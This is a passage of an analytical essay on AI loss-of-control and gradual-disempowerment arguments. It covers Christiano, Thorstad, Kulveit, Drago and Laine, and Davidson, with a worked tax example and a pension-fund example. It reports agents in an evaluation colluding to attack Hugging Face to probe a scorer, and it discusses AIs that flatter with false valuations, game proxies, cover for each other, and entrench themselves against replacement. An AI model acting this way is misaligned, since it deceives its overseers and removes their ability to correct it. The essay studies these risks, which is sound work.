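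Thorstad objects that the same method can support a comforting conclusion. Thorstad replaces "off" with a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. With four of these and the two rooms, there are six outcomes, and a harmless one has the highest reward in two-thirds of the possible orders. So if the first count shows that most agents would avoid shutdown, this one shows that most would choose a harmless state and stay there. Thorstad's more basic objection is that a count of possible rewards is little evidence of which ones an actual agent will have.

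This weakens Christiano's appeal to the wide variety of goals, which is also a kind of counting argument. It weakens his claim about selection less, since that claim requires only that a few influence-seekers appear and then do well. Thorstad's distinction between degrees of power still matters there, because training could favour systems that want people to keep using them, which is a much smaller ambition than taking control from everyone.

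Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes in older AI stories. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence about Part II, because an influence-seeking system would give the same answer.

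### What tests of AI systems have found

Thorstad's objection leaves open what AI systems actually do. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, that feature in accounts of how AI systems could escape human control. For each study, three of the reviewers independently judged whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

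Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it was often unclear whether a model was deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal or repeating patterns suggested by an artificial prompt. The two available studies of autonomous replication, in which a model makes and maintains copies of itself, gave conflicting evidence. The balance of evidence was slightly against situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances. This matters for Part II because a system can't deliberately behave well for a test unless it has some idea that it is being tested. But this verdict was also the least stable, since stricter scoring made the property "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible".

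No study did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that they had more striking positive results to choose from than null ones, which makes their modest verdict more telling. But the evidence may also understate the risk, because it covers only models available up to mid-2025, and the reviewers expect such assessments to lag behind the most capable systems. The reviewers also looked mostly at what models *can* do, while Part II is about what training leads them to *try* to do. They left out passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions they can no longer follow, so their verdict has little bearing on Part I or on the 2025 account.

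### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the agents' records at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation were in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete properly. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

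This looks like proxy optimisation. The score stood in for skill at the task, and the agents pursued the score by means that nobody wanted. The decline of the attack also fits this reading. Activity fell sharply once the agents had found little that would help with the scorer, whereas an influence-seeker would presumably have valued access to another company's systems for its own sake. This is only modest evidence, since many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time. Where agents considered misrepresenting their work, the reasoning METR saw was about the automated scorer, not people.

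Caring only about their own scores does not easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR attributes the willingness to join partly to a general inclination to help "peers". The agents also gained access and allies, so for a few days their behaviour expanded their control over resources, which meets a loose definition of influence-seeking. But Christiano's story depends on systems that want to keep such control after it stops being useful for the score, and METR reports nothing to suggest that these agents did.

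The incident also counts against Thorstad's reassurance about moral understanding. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, and they had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts. They couldn't query the main model involved. They also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most for Part II. The economist Samuel Hammond, whose view appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, treats the agents as misbehaving and uses the term "rogue AI" only for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human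 control.

### Between chasing a score and seeking influence

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a group of motives that lies between the two readings. A *fitness-seeker* is an AI system that wants to do well in training and evaluation, or wants something closely tied to that. The simplest kind wants a high reward for its current task. A "deployment influence-seeker" wants developers to keep using it, even if it gets less reward. Redwood distinguishes both from a *schemer*, which seeks influence to achieve a further long-term goal.

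The July agents look most like the simplest kind, apart from their readiness to help each other. That would be fairly good news, because developers can often give such a system what it wants without giving up much, and it has no obvious reason to care whether other copies succeed. A copy acting as a monitor would probably report misbehaviour if it were rewarded for doing so, at least until the misbehaviour became too subtle for people to recognise. This partly answers Christiano's worry about automated immune systems, but it doesn't apply to deployment influence-seekers, which might cover for each other because a scandal could lead developers to withdraw the whole model.

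Simple fitness-seekers also tend to reveal themselves. They care about their current task, so they have little reason to wait for a better opportunity, and some may not mind being caught later. Christiano's influence-seekers, by contrast, behave well until it is too late to stop them. If misaligned systems misbehave early and visibly, people have more chances to respond, and Redwood suggests that such evidence could help justify a pause or slower, more careful training.

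But Redwood thinks a single copy of a fitness-seeker could adopt a more ambitious goal during a long or difficult task and spread it to others through shared memory or messages. More ambitious systems, or people trying to seize power, could also win over fitness-seekers by promising them rewards. And a capable enough system might decide that taking control is the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward.

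Developers' own response to misbehaviour could have a similar effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training against visible misbehaviour could remove the systems that are easy to notice and leave influence-seekers or schemers behind. This is Christiano's point about seeming nice, and the arithmetic above on clumsy and careful systems shows how it could happen. Developers whose training keeps producing misaligned systems must choose between deploying a model they know to be misaligned, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors. Redwood Research fears that competition will push them towards the second option, which makes the remaining misalignment hardest to see.

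## How institutions could drift from human interests without a misaligned AI

An influence-seeking AI system results from training that went wrong, so better training or testing could in principle prevent it. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without such a fault. It depends on why institutions have served people so far and whether that reason will still hold once institutions can run without people.

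### The six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes six claims, and each needs something further to be true.

1. Economies, states and other large systems respond to what people do and broadly give them what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. The long-run gains in wealth and life expectancy are enough to support this.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, which is *explicit alignment*. The systems also need human labour and thought, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, trained and fairly cooperative. This is *implicit alignment*. For the claim to matter, that need must have caused a good part of the benefits.
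3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken and outcomes may drift away from what people want. This assumes that AI replaces human work instead of making it more valuable, and that laws and habits can't preserve the old outcomes by themselves.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively. A company that profits from addictive products could design more addictive ones, unless AI helps regulators just as much.
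5. The systems influence each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse. Repairs can spread in the same way, so the harm has to spread faster.
6. If the systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive. The drift then has to reach everyone, leaving nobody with both the power and the wish to stop it.

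Explicit and implicit alignment are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Customers can steer companies with their money, but most of them get that money by working. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, but an election result takes effect only if officials and soldiers, who for now are people, carry it out. This is why the paper predicts that both kinds of alignment will weaken together.

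Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. They may be right, but the lack of examples also means there is little direct evidence of what such a society would be like.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive about 60% of national income. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses these figures to show how much influence ordinary people have over the economy. Companies make what people will pay for, and most people can pay because companies need their work.

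CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes Hammer Co., an imaginary manufacturer whose owner can replace the factory workers with faster robots and the office staff with AI agents. The company may still make excellent hammers, but its former workers have less to spend, so their preferences have less influence on what other companies make.

If this happens everywhere, it isn't obvious who will buy the hammers. Drago and Laine (2025) answer in *The Intelligence Curse* that production doesn't need ordinary consumers. Governments want control of territory, companies want to enrich their owners, and a very rich person might want to colonise Mars. Land, energy, computing power and robots would keep their value, and much of the economy could run on trade between those who own them.

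But the change from one kind of economy to the other may not be smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A collapse in consumer spending could leave companies with less money to invest in the next generation of AI, which would slow the process.

Whether wages will collapse is also uncertain. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses a roughly one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

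Culture has so far depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so a movement that persuades its followers to stop eating soon dies out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit disappears once AI systems can produce and spread ideas themselves. An ideology that harms people, or even favours their extinction, would no longer weaken the groups that promote it, because those groups wouldn't depend on human work.

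*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that this is a new danger but doubts that it would go so far. It argues that even if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, people will still choose among it as long as they have money. Those who fall for exploitative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. The objection is reasonable, but copying takes time, and the argument assumes that people keep their spending power, so it is only as strong as the case for optimism about the economy.

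States need people to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the administration. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd risks their refusal, and automated forces would remove that risk. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Politicians would formally keep the final say, but officials might come to see human decisions as inefficient or a security risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the officials might be right, since nobody would want a ten-year-old making big decisions, and well-aligned AI systems might govern better than people do.

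*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through threats and appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which don't work on AI systems. They would also have more unemployed and disaffected citizens. But the point about threats and loyalty matters only if AI systems can escape their operators' control. If the systems follow orders, as the 2025 paper allows, the ruler doesn't need their loyalty, and an AI police force will never side with the disaffected citizens.

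### One country's taxes

To see how the three systems could affect each other, suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, with 60% going to workers as wages and 40% to owners as profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles output, while the workers' share falls to 10%.

| $ billion a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
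| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |

Revenue rises by more than 60% without any change in tax rates. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes this possibility as a virtuous cycle, in which AI enlarges the tax base and governments spend the extra money on infrastructure and other public goods. The government in the example *could* spend its extra revenue this way.

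But it has less reason to. A training scheme might cost $1 billion a year and raise wages by 10%. Before the change, it would bring in an extra $1.8 billion in tax and pay for itself. After the change, it would bring in only $0.6 billion and lose money, even though the government could afford it more easily. A government that wants its citizens to do well would probably still fund the scheme, but it would no longer have a financial motive to do so.

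The obvious remedy is to redistribute $28 billion a year to workers, which would make up the difference between the $42 billion they used to take home after tax and the $14 billion they take home now. To fund this and still spend $26 billion on everything else, the government would have to raise the tax on profits from 20% to about 27%. Owners would still take home $132 billion after tax, up from $32 billion.

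This restores workers' incomes but not their influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another may only shift the burden, in this case to the state. Workers now get two-thirds of their income from the government, which gets only a ninth of its revenue from them. Before, the government would have lost most of its revenue if it had let workers fall into poverty. Now it could cancel the payment without losing any revenue and save $28 billion a year.

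The owners of AI companies supply $48 billion of the government's $54 billion, so ministers have to listen when the owners threaten to leave. The companies can also fund campaigns against the payment, and AI makes these campaigns cheap to produce and tailor to each voter. If enough people come to believe that those who pay little tax should have little say, parliament may cut the payment. People would then have less money for newspapers, charities and parties that might oppose the next cut. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise.

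The process could also stall. Pensioners do little paid work, but in many democracies they are good at protecting their pensions, and a whole population living on government payments would be an even larger group of voters. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and whose labour the state still needs. But it shows that people can keep political influence for a long time after they stop working.

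The example also assumes that the government can collect the tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign multinational runs the AI systems, charges a tax-deductible licence fee and books the profits abroad. If the government doesn't tax this money, about 13% of output leaves the country in every period. In the long run, corporate tax recovers almost none of it, and neither do incentives to locate the computers in the country. A levy on AI revenue works wherever the servers are. A withholding tax on the licence fee raises a similar amount, and it produces the lowest inequality of the options if the government gives the proceeds directly to citizens.

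A government that can't tax AI profits still depends on its citizens' taxes, so it keeps its financial reason to invest in them, but it has less money to do so. The 2025 argument about taxes therefore applies best to countries that host the AI companies or have found a way to tax them.

Timing could be a problem even for those countries. Drago and Laine cite economic modelling in which growth fast enough to pay for a widespread basic income arrives only with general-purpose robots. They expect white-collar workers to start losing their jobs before then.

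### Why owners might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine tell a similar story in terms of bargaining power. They argue that states, companies and bureaucracies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or revolting. If AI can do people's jobs, these institutions no longer need people for taxes or profits. They call the result the intelligence curse and see it as the default outcome, but one that people can still avoid.

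Drago and Laine accept that parents will always want human teachers but doubt that anyone will pay for them. A government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has little incentive to fund schools, and parents without wages can't fund them either. Demand for human teachers therefore may not keep their jobs safe, as a common objection claims it will.

They also expect money to become more powerful. Today a rich investor can struggle to get results because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often attached to their own projects. An AI system with the same talent would have none of these drawbacks, and anyone who could pay for the computing power could run many copies of it. People who start without capital would then lose the usual way of gaining influence, which is to be very good at something. Those who already own capital by then could keep their advantage permanently.

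Drago and Laine support their argument with historical research by McInnes and colleagues on bronze and iron. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the elite, power spread and economic inequality fell. The case suggests that people do better when rulers need them to fight. It is weaker evidence about whether a modern democracy would take away benefits its citizens already have.

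Drago and Laine give three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries. Moral and political ideas changed, societies became rich enough to help, and states had an incentive to want free, prosperous and educated citizens. AI would remove only the incentive, and it should make societies richer. How worried we should be depends on how much of the improvement came from the incentive. They think a great deal of it did, but they don't measure how much.

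### What oil states show

*Rentier states*, which get most of their income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their citizens, are the nearest thing to a test of these ideas. Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison, as do Drago and Laine. Many such countries suffer from a "resource curse", with slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. One explanation is that a government with oil money doesn't need a productive population, only enough investment to extract and export the oil.

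Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They say the intelligence curse is taking hold once other countries' figures look more like those of these three.

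But revenue alone is a poor guide to how well a country's people live. Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree. Norway has a wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while in Congo nearly three in four people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to World Bank figures that Drago and Laine quote.

Drago and Laine take a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president controlled the money, and most people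 stayed in abject poverty. Infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore goes too far when it lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman is evidence against the idea that a state living on resource income will neglect its people's welfare. But it fits well with the 2025 paper's narrower claim that such a state has little incentive to give its people *representation*, since Omanis became healthier under a sultan they could not vote out.

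Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share resource wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because the ruler's underlying incentives stay the same and he can return to repression when the threat passes. They also expect AI to help rulers spot nearly all major threats early, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat an uprising that rulers didn't spot in time.

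Norway is the more hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an effective civil service, before it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are already democracies, so on this evidence they have a decent chance of doing what Norway did.

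There are three reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its government never stopped needing its workers. Second, AI might be able to do the work of civil servants, journalists and soldiers, which oil can't. Norway's institutions protected its citizens from the effects of oil money partly because the people running them were citizens too. Third, oil runs out, which has encouraged countries such as Saudi Arabia to develop other industries that employ people, but a government living on AI profits would have no such deadline.

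### Who ends up with the power

Drago and Laine expect the powerful to be "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". Their best default outcome is a richer, more unequal and completely static version of Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without capital can change anything. In a worse one, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy. Humans die out only in the worst case, through a long process that favours the power of AI over human prosperity.

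Kulveit and colleagues think that the owners would lose control as well. David Duvenaud, a co-author of their paper, said in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future to civilisational forces even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and treats loss of control as the baseline. He expects people to voluntarily hand over increasing power until AI systems control the future and a growing share of its resources, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive that for long.

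In the tax example, the workers' share of income falls from 60% to 10%, but if people own all the companies, people still receive 100% of income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection to the paper's economic argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among a growing number of copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

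For people as a whole to lose out, something has to separate owners from their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers two ways this could happen: governments might give AI systems the right to own property and keep what they earn, or AI systems might manage people's money and represent them badly. Competition doesn't obviously lead to AI ownership, since an investor can let an AI system trade without supervision and still own the profits. Bad representation is more plausible. It resembles the case of Christiano's investors, whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has had an impact, although those advisers are not aligned with their clients.

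Property rights also depend on courts and police, so an automated state could in principle turn against the owners. But it is hard to explain who would give that order and why the people at the top would allow it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. They would want to avoid losing everything, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate now so that the others keep cooperating later. The notes accept that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but give a guess, made after a couple of days' work on the paper, that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment.

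Power concentration looks like the more robust prediction, because it only requires labour to lose its value while ownership continues roughly as it does now. For everyone to lose power, a further step is needed, which the 2025 paper explains less well. People who own little would lose power in either case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with the paper that nobody has to plan this outcome. A small elite could end up with nearly all the power just by letting markets and politics take their course.

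The same notes attempt a more convincing story in which everyone loses. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI products for different customers. People who sometimes let AI systems pursue their own preferences get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as support for AI rights or a lack of interest in what happens in 20 years. Those who object keep some of their wealth by investing it, but they become a shrinking minority. This fills in the missing step without a small elite having to give up power on purpose, by giving the AI systems preferences that their users don't share, even though none of the systems is trying to take over.

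## How well aligned the AI systems are in each account

People in this debate use "misaligned" for very different AI systems, from one that spends some of its user's money on things it prefers to one that plans to seize power. They also use "aligned" both for a system that follows orders and for one that looks after people's deeper interests. Distinguishing five levels of motivation makes it easier to see what each account assumes. An AI system might serve what its users would want on reflection, obey its principal, please its principal, maximise a proxy, or seek influence.

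### Five ways to run a pension fund

Suppose an AI system manages a $10 billion pension fund with 100,000 members. The members elect a board of trustees, which instructs the system. The fund owns shares in hundreds of companies and votes at their annual meetings, so whoever directs the fund has some say in what those companies do. The members control the fund if they could change how it invests and votes, or replace its manager, whenever enough of them wanted to. They could lose this control and still get good pensions.

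In one bad year, the fund loses 8%.

| What the AI is trying to do | What it does about the loss |
|---|---|
| Serve what its users would want on reflection | Reports the loss and raises a related risk that nobody asked about |
| Obey its principal | Reports what the board has asked it to report, then follows the board's orders |
| Please its principal | Puts a generous value on assets that are hard to price and reports a small gain |
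| Maximise a proxy | Looks for the quickest way to repair whichever figure it has to maximise |
| Seek influence | Does whatever makes the board most likely to keep it, which may well be an honest report and a convincing plan |

If the AI serves what its users would want on reflection, the members keep control for as long as they would want to keep it, though they may still leave nearly every investment decision to the system. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in real use of language models, treats such deference as a problem only if it leads to a distorted picture of reality, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect the person's own values.

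*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI with a correctly specified welfare objective and no competitors could rationally erode people's ability to overrule it, because a human veto hinders the system whatever its goal. A manager that cared only about the members' income might encourage them to stop coming to meetings, since a meeting could only block an investment that the manager already thinks is best. The paper compares the result to the mild, provident government that Alexis de Tocqueville feared would keep its citizens in perpetual childhood. But the members may care about having a say as well as about their income. A system that served their considered wishes would then protect the meetings, even if that reduced returns somewhat. The argument is therefore a better reason to distrust a welfare objective that omits this wish than to distrust the top level of the scale.

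An obedient AI does what the board tells it. Suppose the board wants to cut running costs, and the AI correctly reports that consulting members about company votes costs $2 million a year and takes six weeks each time. The board replaces the consultation with the AI's forecast of what members would say, and later asks the AI for lawful ways to hold trustee elections less often. The members have lost most of their control, although the AI has deceived nobody. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same loss of control in governments, where people keep their votes and formal authority.

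The loss isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, even where the AI behaves as its operators intend. Anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. For the pension fund, the obvious correction is the next trustee election, so the members are in serious trouble only if the board has made that election meaningless.

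An AI that tries to please the board takes control from the trustees as well. Suppose the fund really earns 2% a year, but the AI reports 6% by overvaluing private companies whose shares rarely change hands. Leaving aside contributions and pension payments, the trustees would believe after ten years that they had $17.9 billion when they had $12.2 billion. They could sack the manager at any time, but would see no reason to. *Who's in Charge?* argues more generally that someone can act entirely on their own values and still be disempowered because their picture of the world is wrong.

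Stopping the AI from trading and letting it only answer questions wouldn't be enough, because trustees who made every trade themselves would be no better off if they relied on its false valuations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) challenges the old idea that an AI system is safe because it only answers questions, and analyses how a person's power can erode when such a system is optimising something else.

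A proxy-maximising AI can be honest throughout. Suppose its target is a pension fund's funding ratio, which is the fund's assets divided by the amount it would need today to pay the pensions it has promised. That amount depends on the return the fund assumes it will earn. If the fund has $10 billion, owes $20 billion in 20 years and assumes a 3% return, it needs about $11.1 billion now, and its ratio is 90%. If it assumes 5%, it needs only about $7.5 billion, and the ratio rises to 133% with the same assets. The AI could therefore raise the ratio by openly campaigning for rules that allow the higher assumption. The members lose control because their wishes matter to the AI only when they affect the ratio, and it has a reason to oppose any trustee who wants a better measure.

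An influence-seeking AI might be the best manager the fund has ever had. Over the years, it persuades the board to move the records, the audit and the safekeeping of assets onto systems that it runs. When the members vote to replace it, nobody else can work out what each member is owed, and the decision is never carried out. Tests of current models give mixed evidence on how likely such behaviour is.

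The scale ranks the AIs' motives rather than how well the members live, and the members might be richer for 20 years under the influence-seeker than under the flatterer. Even an AI with good motives can seek power. Thorstad notes that a leading mathematical result on power-seeking defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and that seeking power in this sense is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. An AI that sincerely wanted to protect the members' pensions might make itself impossible for them to remove.

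### Where the accounts fall

Part I of *What failure looks like* is about systems that please their principals or maximise proxies. Christiano's misled investors are like the trustees with the inflated valuations, while his police forces are closer to the manager with the funding ratio. Part II is about systems that seek influence.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano defines an intent-aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, which goes slightly beyond obeying instructions. An intent-aligned manager would ask the board what it really meant by "lower running costs". It would have no duty to ask the members what they want, because the board is its operator.

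The accounts from 2025 mostly assume that the AI systems are obedient. Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that do what companies and governments ask, and Drago and Laine describe systems that do what their owners ask. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) assumes only that the systems shut down when asked, don't try to prevent shutdown, and have some minimal intent alignment. Influence-seeking still appears in this account, but within social, political and cultural systems. In the pension fund example, the trustees could switch the AI off at any time, but a trustee who proposed it might lose the next election to a candidate who promised higher returns.

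*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a story in which everyone loses. Its AI systems fall between proxy-maximising and influence-seeking, because they have selfish goals but don't plot to achieve them. In the worst version, people have to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create. If the pension fund's systems earned $500 million in a year and diverted that share, its members would get less than $5 million, or less than $50 each.

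### Aligned with whom?

The five levels describe how faithfully an AI serves its principal but don't specify who that principal is. The obedient pension manager took control from the members because it worked for the board. If it had worked for the members, the same obedience would have protected them, at least until they voted to give up control.

Kulveit developed this point in the comments when he and his co-authors released their paper. Companies, states and other organisations build and deploy most AI systems, and they tend to preserve themselves. If the systems are aligned with these organisations, he expects people to lose power, because the organisations are much less aligned with people than they seem. His impression was also that today's AI systems aren't aligned with individual people, and that nobody is seriously trying to make them so.

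The critic he was answering thought this would not be an existential problem if developers solved single-single alignment. A company's stated purpose is to benefit its shareholders, who gain nothing by dying or losing their power, and democratic governments have a similar duty to citizens. The people who run an organisation would also have to be remarkably careless to hand it to an AI whose mission left them out. The pension fund's trustees may well exclude the members, but it is harder to see why they would exclude themselves.

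Kulveit replied that this overestimates how much control such people have now. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institution they nominally lead, and get power, status and money in return. Much of this happens without their noticing, because they come to believe that what is good for the institution is best. A chair of trustees who has spent ten years pursuing growth may no longer have a separate view of what the fund is for.

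He illustrates the alternatives with the US government. If its AI systems serve the government as an institution, he expects that no human will have real power and officials will rubber-stamp what the systems produce. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight that.

The critical reply to this contains two questions: why wouldn't the officials in charge see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, and why wouldn't an AI loyal to the state pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people? The second is less of a problem for Kulveit than it looks, because a state can protect people very well without letting them decide anything, much as the board can pay good pensions without holding elections.

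Kulveit cites the British monarchy as evidence that formal power can outlive real power by centuries. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over the charges and could spend the proceeds. It still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over the charges or the spending. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly or subtly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after defying Parliament, so later kings had good reason to give way. On that reading, the history looks more like an open takeover followed by prudent concessions.

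Even if every person had their own AI, no AI would represent humanity as a whole. A comment on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* makes a similar point about 18th-century aristocrats. They might have kept their dominance for a few more decades by resisting the industrial revolution, but they were individuals, not a single class with one interest. A loyal adviser might have told each of them to invest in a cotton mill. The commenter finds this comforting and thinks a peaceful handover to AI systems could be acceptable too. Someone who doesn't share that view can take the same history as a warning that loyal advisers would not prevent a similar loss of power.

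### Davidson's dilemma

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. If the AI systems seek power, the threat is the familiar one of AI takeover. If they are aligned, the people who own and command them stay in charge, whether they seized that position or gained it through markets and politics. That leaves an intermediate case, in which the systems are persistently somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Davidson considers this case distinct and interesting, and likens it to Christiano's "whimper" with perhaps somewhat better alignment.

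He doubts that the intermediate case would last. While society drifted for years, people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, their successors would be better aligned and make faster progress. If they secretly held the work back, they would be power-seekers. He allows for a third possibility, in which the systems want only their reward, so they neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds. He thinks people would probably notice this.

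A commenter summarizing what they took to be Kulveit's view gave two reasons why the intermediate case might last longer. Some misalignment may show only over long periods, and companies may build AI that is superhuman at profitable work but poor at spotting such misalignment. The flattering pension manager shows how the first could happen. After three months, its reports are off by about $100 million on a $10 billion fund, which an auditor could put down to an ordinary disagreement about valuation, but after ten years the gap is $5.7 billion.

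One of Kulveit's co-authors objected to the dilemma. He argued that relying on misalignment hardly weakens a scenario, since today's systems aren't aligned either. He also thought it unfair to ask whether gradual disempowerment is as plausible as AI takeover, when the relevant question is whether it is plausible enough to deserve attention. Davidson accepted the second point and qualified his summary.

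Another commenter suggested that the two halves of the dilemma are connected, because even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. Terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their populations, arguably because they needed them. The suggestion seems right, and it means that an account can involve misaligned AI and still depend on the institutional argument, since the same flaw in an AI system could do much more damage in a society where people were no longer economically necessary.

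### "What the developer wants and approves"

Kulveit replied that convincing versions of his account need neither misalignment nor concentrated human power, on a fairly common meaning of "aligned". On that meaning, an aligned AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He conceded that his account does need misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want with more knowledge and clearer thinking, or simply that the AI has solved AI safety.

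On the five-level scale, Kulveit defends the version of the story in which the AI systems are obedient. The flattering pension manager would fail his test, because the trustees approve of its reports but don't want false ones. Someone asked him whether the AI systems in Christiano's "you get what you measure" are substantially less aligned than his definition requires. Most of them are by this test, which separates Kulveit's account from that scenario more clearly than Davidson's comparison does.

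Davidson welcomed the clarification but still disagreed. If AI systems were as well aligned as Kulveit's definition requires, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another participant pointed out that this comparison is odd, because systems that well aligned presumably wouldn't seek power either. Davidson seems to mean that most of the danger lies in worlds where AI systems don't meet the definition.

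Davidson also thought that people could have AI systems invest for them, and that only egregious misalignment would make this fail. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. So even a loyal AI adviser may not keep its client from falling behind. But another commenter noted that the same rules restrict AI systems at least as much, which leaves the advantage with the humans who are allowed to invest. The example therefore supports Davidson's prediction that power will concentrate among people.

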